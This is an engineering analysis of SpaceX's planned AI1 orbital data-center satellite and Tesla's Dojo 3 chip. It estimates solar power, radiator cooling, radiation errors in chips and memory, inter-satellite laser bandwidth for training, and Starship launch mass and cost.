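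SpaceX doesn't appear to have revised AI1 since then. Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* gave the same power and radiator area in July. In October, SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026) described a more powerful craft with onboard computing, but its name suggests a version of the Starlink internet satellite rather than a new AI1.

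### Solar panel area

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, and a solar cell turns only part of it into electricity. AI1's panels would produce 150 kilowatts in total, at 250 watts per square meter, according to Quartz (2026). That output implies an efficiency of about 18 percent, the same figure that Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, estimated for the cells of SpaceX's Starlink V3. AI1 borrows heavily from that satellite. The two figures give nearly the same panel area:

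- From SpaceX's output: 150,000 W ÷ 250 W/m² = 600 m²
- From 18 percent cells: 150,000 W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.18) = 612 m²

An array of 600 square meters fits the published dimensions. Along a 70-meter span, it would have to average 8.6 meters wide, which is less than the craft's 20-meter height.

Using the gallium arsenide cells on the newest panels of the International Space Station (ISS), which convert 30.7 percent of sunlight into electricity, would reduce the array's area to about 360 square meters. But Gaalema and colleagues roughly estimate that those panels cost $50 to $100 per watt, compared with $10 to $30 for silicon.

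In *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) assumes that 88 to 95 percent of a panel's output reaches the satellite's main power supply and that panels lose 5 to 25 percent of their output over a mission. If AI1 lost 10 percent between the panels and the power supply, and its panels lost 10 percent of their output over the mission, it would have 121.5 kilowatts at the end of its life (150 × 0.9 × 0.9). That covers the average load of 120 kilowatts but leaves only 1.5 kilowatts for pumps, lasers and steering. At a 150-kilowatt peak, the satellite would have to draw on batteries even when new.

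Turyshev's main example, a satellite with one megawatt of computing, has 5,640 square meters of panels. Scaled down to 120 kilowatts, it would have 677 square meters, about 13 percent more than AI1 would.

### Orbits with near-constant sunlight

SpaceX plans to put AI1 in a sun-synchronous orbit, whose plane turns once a year so that it keeps the same angle to the Sun. Only the *dawn-dusk* type, which follows the line between day and night, provides nearly constant sunlight. A sun-synchronous satellite that crosses the equator at noon and midnight passes through Earth's shadow on every orbit.

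Even in a dawn-dusk orbit, a satellite at 600 kilometers spends some time in Earth's shadow. With the geometry in Turyshev's study, it avoids the shadow only while the Sun is more than 66 degrees from the orbital plane. Because Earth's axis is tilted, that angle falls to about 59 degrees around one solstice. For roughly three months a year, the satellite would pass through shadow on every 97-minute orbit, for up to 21 minutes each time. Over the year, it would be in sunlight about 96 percent of the time.

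Batteries could power the satellite for those 21 minutes, but they would need to supply about 41 kilowatt-hours to sustain 120 kilowatts. Based on mid-range values from Turyshev for battery weight, wear and safe discharge, they would weigh close to half a ton, on a satellite that weighs around two tons by SpaceX's figures. SpaceX might prefer to slow the chips down during that time.

SpaceX also requested orbits tilted 30 degrees from the FCC, and these are much worse for solar power. With 38 percent of an orbit in shadow, the panels must run the computers and recharge the batteries in the remaining 62 percent. If the batteries return 90 percent of the energy put into them, the array must be 68 percent larger, or about 1,000 square meters for AI1.

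### The temperature of the radiator

The heat that a radiator sheds in space rises steeply with its temperature:

P = εσA(T⁴ − T₀⁴)

P is the heat in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters and T is the radiator's temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity, ε, is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, which has a value of 1, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. T₀ is the effective temperature of the surroundings, which makes no practical difference when the radiator faces only deep space, at about 3 kelvins.

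At peak, AI1 must shed about 150 kilowatts. The result depends on what SpaceX means by 110 square meters. A flat panel has two faces, and if both radiate, 110 square meters of panel gives 220 square meters of radiating area. With an emissivity of 0.9 and no absorbed heat:

- Both faces radiate (220 m²): T⁴ = 150,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220) = 1.34 × 10¹⁰, so T = 340 K, or 67°C
- 110 m² is the total area: T⁴ = 2.67 × 10¹⁰, so T = 404 K, or 131°C

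SpaceX almost certainly means 110 square meters of panel with both faces radiating. Otherwise the radiator would be at 131°C, and the chips would have to be even hotter for heat to flow into it. Nvidia's processors automatically slow down at 105°C.

*AsterMind V1* (2026), a paper on computing in orbit, cites an estimate that about 4 square meters of panel can shed 4 kilowatts at 45°C if both sides face deep space. That is one kilowatt per square meter, the same ratio as in SpaceX's March design. AI1 would have to shed 1.36 kilowatts per square meter at peak, so its radiator has to be hotter than 45°C.

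### Adding sunlight and heat from Earth

A radiator 600 kilometers up also absorbs heat. Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter, and it fills about a quarter of the view from each face of a panel turned edge-on to the planet. At an emissivity of 0.9, each face absorbs 54 watts per square meter (240 × 0.25 × 0.9). Reflected sunlight adds a few more, bringing the total to about 60. In the formula, this has the same effect as raising T₀ from 3 to 185 kelvins.

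The satellite's solar panels block part of the radiator's view of space, and Turyshev accounts for this in one example by reducing the emitted heat by 15 percent. If one face of the radiator points at the Sun, a white coating that absorbs 20 percent of sunlight adds 272 watts of heat per square meter of that face.

| Conditions, each added to those above | Radiator at 120 kW | Radiator at 150 kW |
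|---|---|---|
| Deep space only | 48°C | 67°C |
| Heat from Earth, with the panel edge-on to Earth and Sun | 57°C | 74°C |
| Solar panels block 15 percent of the view | 71°C | 88°C |
| Full sunlight on one face | 88°C | 104°C |

AI1 can avoid the case in the last row by keeping its radiator edge-on to the Sun, which is easy in a dawn-dusk orbit because the Sun stays on the same side. The second and third rows give the realistic range. How close AI1 comes to the second row depends on where SpaceX mounts the radiator.

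The chips have to be hotter than the radiator because heat must pass from the silicon through the package, a metal cold plate and the coolant, and the temperature drops at each step. For Nvidia's Rubin processor, Gaalema and colleagues estimate that the silicon is 40 to 45 degrees hotter than the coolant. They conclude that the coolant can't be warmer than 60°C to keep the processor below 105°C at full speed.

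AI1 could meet that limit at 120 kilowatts if its radiator had a nearly clear view of space. The coolant would be too warm at 120 kilowatts if the view were partly blocked, and at 150 kilowatts in any of these conditions.

SpaceX could solve this without a new chip by spreading the work over more processors, because the temperature gap is roughly proportional to the heat each processor produces. If SpaceX ran each Rubin at 1,200 watts instead of its full 1,800, the gap would fall from about 43 degrees to 29, and the coolant could reach 76°C. AI1 would then carry up to 100 processors instead of 67 for the same 120 kilowatts, and SpaceX would have to buy the extra 33.

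### What a hotter chip gains

Musk wants D3 to run hotter than a chip on Earth because a radiator's output rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If D3 could work with coolant at 80°C (353 K) instead of Rubin's limit of 60°C (333 K), the radiator would need only (333 ÷ 353)⁴ = 0.79 times the area. A panel shedding 150 kilowatts into deep space would shrink from about 120 square meters to 95. The reduction is slightly larger near Earth, because absorbed heat takes up a bigger share of a cooler radiator's capacity.

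But the saving is per watt of heat, and a hotter chip usually produces more heat for the same work. A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through, and this *leakage* grows with temperature. Designers can choose transistors that leak less, but these need a higher voltage, so they use more energy each time they switch.

Gaalema and colleagues estimated the combined effect for Rubin. Only the 45°C row uses Nvidia's published operating point, and they extrapolated from it to the other coolant temperatures. The last two columns extend their estimates to a satellite that does a fixed amount of work, assuming the radiator is at the coolant's temperature and absorbs no outside heat.

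| Coolant | Clock speed | Energy per token | Radiator area for the same work | Solar panel area for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35°C | 2.60 GHz | 0.204 J | 109 | 96 |
| 45°C | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 J | 100 | 100 |
| 60°C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J | 107 | 129 |
| 85°C | 1.35 GHz | 0.322 J | 94 | 151 |

A *token* is the word or piece of a word that a language model processes at each step. The areas are scaled so that the area at 45°C is 100.

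Running a chip like Rubin hot gains almost nothing. Between 35°C and 85°C the radiator area changes by only about 15 percent, because the extra heat cancels most of the benefit of the higher temperature. The required solar panel area grows by more than half. The clock is also 43 percent slower at 85°C than at 45°C, so SpaceX would need many more chips.

Tesla would therefore have to design D3 to leak much less than Rubin at high temperatures. Raising the temperature from 60°C to 80°C would shrink the radiator's area only if the energy per token rose by less than 26 percent, and any rise would require more solar panels. Tesla has disclosed nothing about D3's leakage.

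Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin instead propose spreading small computing modules across the back of the solar panels, so that each square panel, 1.7 meters on a side, cools its own kilowatt of processors. The silicon would stay near 40°C, and the satellite would need no pumps or separate radiator. The processors would be far apart, so the team intends the design for inference only. The distance would hinder a training chip such as D3 more.

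### Chip life and the limit set by HBM

Heat also shortens a chip's life. Engineers estimate this effect with the Arrhenius equation, which relates the rate of chemical and physical wear to temperature. Assuming an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a typical value for silicon, a chip at 105°C wears out about 3.3 times as fast as one at 85°C. A data center can replace a failed processor within hours, but nobody would repair AI1 in orbit, so its chips would have to last for the whole mission, about five years for satellites in low orbits.

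D3's stacked memory sets a firmer limit. Micron's *HBM3E Product Brief* (2023) gives an operating range of 0 to 105°C for the company's 24 GB and 36 GB stacks. The charges that store bits drain faster when the memory is hot, so the chip has to rewrite its data more often, which uses energy and takes time away from useful work. The newer HBM4 is unlikely to tolerate much more heat. Its stacks have up to 16 layers, and Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software, lists thermal management among the new difficulties of taller stacks.

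This conflicts with Musk's wish for a hotter chip. Tesla could probably design processor circuits that work above 105°C, but the HBM sits millimeters away in the same package, usually under the same cold plate. The D1's SRAM could run about as hot as the rest of the die. Tesla gave up that advantage when it chose HBM for D3.

Tesla has two ways around the problem. It could send the coolest liquid past the memory first and let the processor run hotter, but it would have to keep the two thermally separate inside one package. It could also make the radiator hotter without making the chip hotter, by narrowing the temperature gap between them. If the silicon and memory stayed at 95°C and Tesla cut the gap from 43 degrees to 15, the coolant could run at 80°C instead of 52°C. The second approach looks more promising because it avoids most of the extra leakage and wear. But it would also work with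 Nvidia's chips, so it gives SpaceX no particular reason to wait for D3.

### The argument over cooling

The usual objection to orbital data centers is that electronics are hard to cool in a vacuum. Cooling depends on the radiator, which Turyshev does not treat as "a secondary packaging detail". He calculates that a radiator absorbing heat equal to 40 percent of what it emits needs 67 percent more area than one that absorbs none. He also warns that large radiators are exposed to punctures. By his formula, a radiator with 220 square meters of surface and a single coolant loop would have a 90 percent chance of surviving five years intact only if damaging particles struck less than once a year per 10,000 square meters.

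Musk calls the dispute "a bizarre debate". At the March event he said that the radiator was a small fraction of the size of the solar arrays and that SpaceX already cooled 10,000 satellites in orbit, according to SpaceNews. The size comparison holds for AI1, whose radiator panels would have 18 percent of the area of its solar panels. SpaceX's experience is less relevant because AI1 would have to shed six times as much heat as a Starlink V2 Mini, and most of that heat would come from a single rack of processors. A V2 Mini has about 100 square meters of solar panels, which produce 25 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter.

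*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026), a study from Eindhoven, partly supports Musk, though it is otherwise skeptical of training in orbit. Van Berkel set the radiator's temperature to 370 kelvins (97°C), the temperature at which Musk said GPUs operate, and found that cooling 100 kilowatts without active refrigeration "looks plausible". To keep the calculation simple, he left out emissivity, absorbed heat and the temperature drop between chip and radiator. With Rubin's drop of 43 degrees, a chip at 97°C needs coolant at 54°C, and a radiator at that temperature emits 39 percent less heat per square meter. By van Berkel's method, AI1 would need 71 square meters of panel at peak. SpaceX has chosen 110, so it evidently isn't counting on a radiator at 370 kelvins.

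The research group Forethought also considers the problem solvable. Its *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that new carbon-fiber radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for ISS-era radiators. AI1 depends on such an improvement, because at 13 watts per kilogram a 150-kilowatt radiator would weigh 11.5 tons, several times as much as the whole satellite. At Forethought's figures it would weigh 0.4 to 0.9 tons. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has yet deployed such radiators at the scale of an orbital data center.

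SpaceX also advertises that its satellites would cut the power used for cooling by an order of magnitude. This is plausible because AI1 needs pumps but no chillers or fans. If the ammonia warms by 10 degrees on its way past the processors and the pumps push against a pressure of 2 bar at 50 percent efficiency, they draw about 2 kilowatts, or 1.4 percent of the total power. Many data centers on the ground use 10 to 30 percent of their power for cooling. The design saves only electricity, and the satellite has to carry the added weight of the radiator.

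By these calculations, a radiator of 110 square meters can cool 120 kilowatts of AI processors at temperatures silicon survives, which supports SpaceX's position. The solar panels take up far more room than the radiator. The critics are right that the margin is thin. Scaled to AI1's computing power, Turyshev's main example would have 300 square meters of radiating surface, compared with AI1's 220, counting both sides. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes an even more cautious design, with about 6 square meters of radiator for every 2 kilowatts and electronics at about 80°C. At that ratio, AI1 would need a radiator panel of 360 square meters instead of 110.

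SpaceX plans to fly the first AI1 prototypes in early 2027, Notebookcheck reported. If their radiators run near 57°C at the average load, Nvidia's processors could work at nearly full speed and SpaceX would have little thermal reason to switch to D3. If the radiators run nearer 71°C, a chip that tolerates warmer coolant would be much more valuable.

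## Tests of chips, memory and laser links for orbit

Google has tested its AI processor, the TPU (tensor processing unit), in a particle beam and in orbit as part of Project Suncatcher, its research project on AI data centers in space. The results are relevant to D3 because the TPU also uses HBM. A startup, Starcloud, has flown an Nvidia H100 in space.

### Two kinds of radiation damage

Most of the particles that harm chips at AI1's altitude are protons from Earth's radiation belt. A smaller number are cosmic rays, including heavier atomic nuclei from outside the solar system.

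Some radiation damage builds up over years as charge collects in a chip's thin insulating layers. The chip's transistors leak more current, switch at the wrong voltage and eventually fail. Engineers call the accumulated radiation the *total ionizing dose* and measure it in *rads*, a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram.

A *single-event effect* is the immediate result of one particle striking a chip. The particle leaves a trail of charge that can flip a stored bit or change the result of a calculation. If no circuit detects the error, the result is *silent data corruption*. A particle can also freeze a chip until it restarts, or cause *latch-up*, in which current flows straight through the silicon until something cuts the power. Latch-up can burn out a chip and becomes more likely as the chip gets hotter, which is a drawback of running D3 hot, as Musk wants to do.

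The harm from a flipped bit depends on its position. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for AI, flipping the last bit of the number 0.5 changes it by less than 1 percent. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The small change has little effect on a neural network, but the large one can ruin an answer or, in training, corrupt the update to the whole model.

### Shielding, error correction and hardened chips

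Google estimated radiation doses assuming shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum. An aluminum box of that thickness around a server rack, with about 9 square meters of surface, would weigh roughly 250 kilograms, an eighth of AI1's mass. Other parts of the satellite can provide some of this shielding. The shielding reduces the dose by stopping electrons and slow protons, but fast protons pass through and still flip bits.

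*Error correction* deals with many of those flips. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. The memory controller can also *scrub* the memory, reading through it regularly to repair single errors before a second one hits the same 64 bits. Neither method catches arithmetic mistakes. To catch those, a satellite can do each calculation three times and take the majority result, but this would cut AI1's useful computing from 120 kilowatts to 40.

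A *radiation-hardened* chip is built with memory cells that need more charge to flip, insulation that blocks latch-up and duplicates of critical circuits. Starlink satellites use hardened versions of two chips, made on 18- and 7-nanometer processes, according to van Berkel. He rules out hardening for AI processors because it is expensive, slows the chip and leaves it several manufacturing generations behind.

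If he is right, the "radiation-hardened" Terafab chips that SpaceX's finance chief described would be a poor choice, at least if they are hardened in the traditional sense. The more error-tolerant D3 that Musk described in March would be more practical. The survey *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends using hardened parts only for the functions that need them, and ordinary accelerators with checks and backups for the rest. On a D3 satellite, the computer that controls steering and power would be an obvious candidate for hardening.

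### Google's proton-beam tests

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports the first published radiation tests of a processor of this class. The researchers put a Trillium TPU and its AMD host server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The beam was 8 centimeters wide, so it covered both the processor and its HBM. It came from below because the main heat sink would have blocked it from above. During the exposure, the TPU ran memory stress tests, arithmetic tests that made little use of memory, and a complete transformer model.

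The team expected a dose of about 150 rads a year in a sun-synchronous orbit, or 750 over a five-year mission. They exposed one chip to 15,000 rads, 20 times the five-year dose, and saw no permanent failure from it. HBM was the part most sensitive to the dose, and the memory stress tests became irregular after 2,000 rads, 2.7 times the five-year dose.

Single particles caused a silent error in the processor's logic and SRAM about every 17 rads, and an uncorrectable error in HBM about every 44 rads. At 150 rads a year, one TPU would make a silent error every 41 days. If it ran one inference a second, about one result in three million would be wrong. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered that rate probably acceptable for inference but wrote that the effect on training "requires further study".

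Training is more vulnerable to errors because a single job uses many chips. The table applies Trillium's error rates to satellites with 67 processors each, the number of Nvidia Rubins that AI1 could run at full power.

| Processors in the job | Average time between silent errors | Average time between uncorrectable memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 days | 107 days |
| 67 (one satellite) | 15 hours | 38 hours |
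| 6,700 (100 satellites) | 9 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 536,000 (8,000 satellites) | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

An uncorrectable memory error at least gives a warning, so the software can go back to the last saved copy of the model. A job on 100 satellites could tolerate doing this every 23 minutes if saving and restarting were quick. A job on 8,000 satellites would make hardly any progress between errors, unless the software could replace the affected part without stopping the rest. Silent errors are harder to handle, because the processors average their corrections and one bad value can reach every copy of the model. Software can reject absurdly large values, but not errors that look plausible.

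The errors would also come in bursts, because satellites in low orbits encounter most of their protons over the South Atlantic, where the radiation belt dips closest to Earth. *AI Infrastructure in Space* suggests adjusting the rate of scrubbing and saving to the risk at each point in the orbit.

At the rates measured in the test, the host server's ordinary processor and memory would together cause a crash about every 17 months, compared with every 33 years for the TPU. A radiation-tolerant D3 would therefore solve only part of the problem, since its memory, power and control electronics would also need to tolerate radiation.

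### What the results mean for D3

The dose result is good news for D3. With similar memory and shielding, it should survive five years in the orbit Google assumed.

The move from SRAM to HBM isn't clearly a step backward either, because SRAM and logic caused more of the single-particle errors. But D3 would probably have much more memory than Trillium's 32 GB. A D3 package with 288 GB, the size assumed earlier for illustration, would have nine times as much. If errors rise in proportion to memory, each package would have an uncorrectable error every 12 days, and a satellite with 56 packages would have one every five hours. Tesla could reduce this rate with stronger error correction, but would lose some capacity and speed.

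The tests leave out several conditions that D3 would face:

- Google used only protons. Heavy nuclei leave far more charge along their path, so engineers normally use them to test for latch-up.
- At full strength the beam delivered five years' dose in 45 seconds. Damage can develop differently when the same dose arrives slowly.
- Tesla wants D3 to run hotter than a chip on Earth, while Google cooled its TPU with normal heat sinks.
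- SpaceX may operate satellites at up to about 1,000 kilometers, where the dose is higher than at the 650 kilometers of Google's proposed constellation.

D3 will also have different circuits from Trillium and probably newer memory, so Tesla will have to repeat the tests on its own chip. Beam time costs much less than a launch, and a result from D3 itself would be more useful than any comparison with Trillium.

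### Processors that have run in orbit

Starcloud launched its first satellite, carrying an H100, in November 2025. The satellite was mainly meant to test whether a powerful GPU could work reliably despite vacuum, radiation and repeated heating and cooling, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. The chip offered about 100 times the computing power of any earlier system in space.

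Starcloud says that in December the satellite ran a version of Google's Gemini and trained nanoGPT. It calls this the first training of a language model on a spacecraft. NanoGPT is the successor to minGPT, the teaching model that ran on Tesla's first Dojo tile in 2021. Training it on one GPU shows that the arithmetic works in orbit, but doesn't test the exchange of data between processors that makes large training jobs difficult. Starcloud's summary of the mission doesn't include the run time, power draw or error count.

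Google launched its Suncatcher prototype satellite on 1 October 2026. Google built it with the satellite company Planet and sent it up on a SpaceX rideshare flight, according to *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026). By the end of the month, an onboard Gemma 4 model had answered a prompt from the ground with a haiku.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* that the satellite carries four TPUs but generates at most 1 kilowatt, so it can run only one at a time, for about 20 minutes. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, put the limit at 15 minutes and attributed it to heat. Power and heat may both limit the run time. AI1 is supposed to supply 120 times as much power and shed the heat continuously, so Google's prototype is a weak test of SpaceX's cooling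 design. Even so, Rojas reported that the prototype's radiators were among its heaviest parts.

Google has not yet reported error rates from orbit. It hopes to operate the satellite for a year, which may be too short to measure them well. Even if one TPU ran for 20 minutes on every orbit, it would have only about two silent errors over the year, based on the beam results. Beals fairly called the mission "a very minimal test". It can show that the chips survived launch and work in a vacuum, but the beam tests will remain the better evidence on errors until many more processors have flown.

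### Why training needs fast links

A single AI1-sized satellite couldn't train a leading model in a useful time. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, so training a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A 120-kilowatt rack can perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and typically uses about half of that capacity, by van Berkel's figures. At that rate, the job would take the satellite 11 years, more than twice its expected life.

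A hundred satellites could finish training in 42 days if they never had to wait for each other. In the usual method, each satellite holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. The satellites average their corrections to keep the copies the same before they begin the next step.

Suppose the satellites process 16 million tokens per step, as Meta did later in training its largest Llama 3 model. Each satellite gets 160,000 tokens and computes for 3.8 seconds. At 2 bytes per parameter, its corrections take up 2 TB. It has to send about twice that amount, once while the satellites add up the corrections and again while they distribute the result. The table shows how long this takes, assuming the satellites don't compute and communicate at the same time.

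| Link | Speed in each direction | Exchange per step | Whole training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink laser | 100 gigabits a second | 320 seconds | 9.6 years |
| Google's bench test | 800 gigabits a second | 40 seconds | 1.3 years |
| Google's target | 10,000 gigabits a second | 3.2 seconds | 76 days |
| Rack on the ground, as van Berkel models it | 57,600 gigabits a second | 0.6 seconds | 48 days |

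With today's Starlink lasers, the processors would sit idle almost 99 percent of the time. Overlapping computing with communication would help at the faster speeds, but not much at 100 gigabits per second. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would increase the share of idle time because it reduces the computing without reducing the size of the corrections.

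Connections inside a rack are faster still. Each processor in an Nvidia GB300 rack can send 900 GB a second to the others. That is 72 times the capacity of a Starlink laser, which everything on a satellite would have to share.

### How fast laser links could become

A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the received power falls with the square of the distance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated that a link over 5,000 kilometers, with 10-centimeter telescopes, delivers at most 1.6 microwatts. The equipment for 10 terabits (10,000 gigabits) a second sends 24 colors of light through one telescope and needs to receive about 240 microwatts. At 300 kilometers the received power would be about 440 microwatts, which is enough.

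So far, Google has demonstrated 800 gigabits a second in each direction over a short path on a laboratory bench. That is eight times Starlink's speed but less than a tenth of the target. The satellites would also have to keep their beams aimed at each other while moving. Stanciuc reported that Google plans to test laser links between two satellites in 2027.

Its proposed constellation has 81 satellites within a kilometer of a central one, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. At that range, each pair could use several beams side by side. According to *AstraLLM* (2026), a design for running language models on satellites, distributed training needs tight formations like this one. AstraLLM's own design is only for inference and spaces its satellites evenly around their orbits, following SpaceX's filings with the FCC.

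Spacing the satellites evenly may be less of an obstacle than that suggests. An orbit at 600 kilometers is about 43,800 kilometers around, so 146 evenly spaced satellites would be 300 kilometers apart. They could pass corrections around the ring at 10 terabits a second if SpaceX had lasers that fast. A signal would take about 0.15 seconds to go all the way around, which would be short compared with the computing time.

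Van Berkel studied a much larger system and was more pessimistic. He compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites in a flat grid or a cube, and calculated how much data one half of each network could send to the other:

- Ground network: 28,800 TB a second
- Satellites in a cube: 10 TB a second
- Satellites in a flat grid: 2.25 TB a second

He concluded that training in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much, though he called this a rough indication. He wrote that affordable training of leading models there within two or three years is "not credible" and that even ten years looks optimistic.

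Part of the gap comes from his assumptions. He used Starlink's 100-gigabit lasers and a million tokens per step, which leaves each satellite only 125 tokens to process between exchanges. By his formula, the cube is about 400 times slower than the ground network. With 10-terabit lasers it would be only about 4 times slower, and more tokens per step would reduce the gap further. Neither change would remove the longer delays across a large network or the difficulty of keeping thousands of satellites in formation. His estimate is a good guide to what current lasers could do, but a weaker one for the 2030s, when D3 might fly in large numbers.

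He also saw no obvious alternative to the averaging step, but satellites could do it less often. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, groups of processors train separately for about 500 steps before they combine their results. In the 100-satellite example, the processors would compute for 32 minutes and then exchange results for 320 seconds, so they would be busy 86 percent of the time even with Starlink's lasers. But DeepMind's original tests used models of at most 400 million parameters, and a model may learn less from the same text when many groups train separately.

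### What suits a single satellite

Inference avoids most of these problems because a satellite can answer a request without help from the others. When a language model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier text in the *KV cache*. The heaviest traffic to and from this cache stays inside one satellite, according to *AstraLLM*. Short copper wires can carry that traffic. Gaalema and colleagues planned for 800 gigabits a second over half a meter of copper, the same speed Google reached with lasers in a bench test.

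Very large models or many users might still need several satellites. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways to divide the work. In the first, one satellite reads the prompt and sends the KV cache to another, which writes the answer. This transfer happens once per request, so the satellites can be up to a thousand kilometers apart if the link is fast enough. The second method splits the model's layers between satellites, which send small messages back and forth for every token. If a model had 60 such layers and the satellites were a thousand kilometers apart, light's travel time alone would add 0.4 seconds per token, which is too slow for a conversation.

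Starcloud also seems to have shifted from training to inference. It titled its 2024 white paper "Why we should train AI in space", but the $250 million it raised in August 2026 is for running inference in orbit (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*).

D3 could do part of a model's training in orbit through reinforcement learning, with each satellite making its attempts separately. A data center on the ground could calculate the corrections and send up new parameters from time to time. For a trillion-parameter model, sending 2 TB of parameters would take 80 seconds at 200 gigabits a second, the rate a NASA satellite achieved over a laser link with the ground in 2023, provided clouds didn't block the link. A bit flip would usually spoil one attempt, which the scoring program could reject, rather than the whole model. In this role, D3's HBM would matter more than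 any fast connections to chips on other satellites.

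## Estimates of launch, cost and schedule

Musk expects to need Dojo 3 when SpaceX is launching 10 gigawatts of computing a year, which would take about 83,000 AI1 satellites annually, or 228 a day. SpaceX is building a factory for them in Bastrop, Texas, and plans to make thousands, starting as soon as late 2027. Launching 5,000 a year would add only 0.6 gigawatts of computing annually.

### The weight of 10 gigawatts

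TechSpot reported that Musk assumed about 100 kilowatts of computing per ton of satellite in a February 2026 email to employees. At that ratio, satellites with 10 gigawatts of computing would weigh 100,000 metric tons and require 1,000 Starship launches carrying 100 tons each.

AI1 falls short of that ratio. SpaceX lists it at 70 kilowatts per ton but doesn't specify whether this is average or peak power. If the figure is based on the average of 120 kilowatts, the satellite weighs 1.7 tons. If it is based on the peak of 150 kilowatts, the satellite weighs 2.1 tons and has only 56 kilowatts of average power per ton.

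Outside estimates of the mass are two to four times as high. *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), an analysis of launch costs, estimates 41.4 tons per megawatt for its reference design. Turyshev's one-megawatt satellite would weigh 34 to 59 tons.

| Basis | Computing per ton | Weight of 10 gigawatts | Flights at 100 tons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's email | 100 kW | 100,000 tons | 1,000 |
| SpaceX's figures for AI1 | 56 to 70 kW | 143,000 to 179,000 tons | 1,430 to 1,790 |
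| *The $200/kg Threshold* | 24 kW | 414,000 tons | 4,140 |
| Turyshev | 17 to 29 kW | 340,000 to 590,000 tons | 3,400 to 5,900 |

SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton is ambitious. It allows 14 to 18 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing, while Turyshev allows 17 for the solar panels alone. By van Berkel's figures, a Starlink V3 weighs about two tons and has 250 square meters of panels. AI1 would have to fit 600 square meters of panels, a large radiator and a rack's worth of processors into roughly the same weight. A ground-based Nvidia rack of the same power weighs about 1.4 tons by itself. SpaceX can leave out much of the rack's frame, and AI1 doesn't need the V3's large antennas, but the figure is a design goal until SpaceX has built the satellite.

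### What Starship has carried so far

By mid-November 2026 Starship had flown 15 times and reached orbit twice. Flight 13, in July, released the first Starlink V3 satellites (Boyle 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*), but they burned up in the atmosphere because the flight was suborbital.

Starship's Flight 14 put 26 V3 satellites into orbit at an altitude of 270 kilometers on 28 September. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early, and SpaceX cut the mission from ten hours to just over three (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*).

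Flight 15 released another 26 Starlink satellites in November. EconoTimes' *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf* (2026) reported that SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages at the launch site, but a fault sent the booster into the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX caught the upper stage when it returned on 14 November, the first such catch after an orbital flight, according to Jewett's *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time* (2026).

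At two tons each, 26 satellites weigh 52 tons. If flight 15 also carried V3s, Starship has put about 104 tons of satellites into orbit. The same weight of AI1 satellites would supply about 7 megawatts, and 10 gigawatts is nearly 1,400 times that. SpaceX may not have filled the rocket on these test flights, so Starship may be able to carry more than 52 tons.

Starship's flight rate needs to improve more than its payload. Starship flew four times in 2026 up to mid-November, and its two orbital flights were 47 days apart. SpaceX would need four or five flights a day to launch 10 gigawatts of AI1 satellites a year. Boyle reported that Musk estimated in September that hourly flights were two to three years away. Hourly flights would be enough to launch 10 gigawatts a year at any of the weights in the table, but SpaceX has not yet shown that it can fly the same upper stage twice.

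### What a launch could cost

Forethought calculated how the cost per kilogram depends on reuse, assuming that a booster costs $60 million to build and an upper stage $30 million. The last column below is Forethought's cost per flight divided by the 52 tons that flight 14 carried.

| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost per flight | Cost per kg at Forethought's payload | Cost per kg at 52 tons |
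|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | $475 (200 tons) | $1,830 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | $228 (180 tons) | $790 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | $93 (150 tons) | $270 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | $51 (150 tons) | $150 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | $19 (150 tons) | $56 |

Reusing the upper stage as well as the booster cuts the cost by more than half, which is why the November catch matters. But SpaceX also has to raise the payload, because at 52 tons the cost would stay above $250 per kilogram even with ten flights per vehicle. The heat shield is the main uncertainty. Musk has called a reusable one the "biggest remaining problem", and if SpaceX has to repair the shield after each flight, both the cost and the time between flights will rise.

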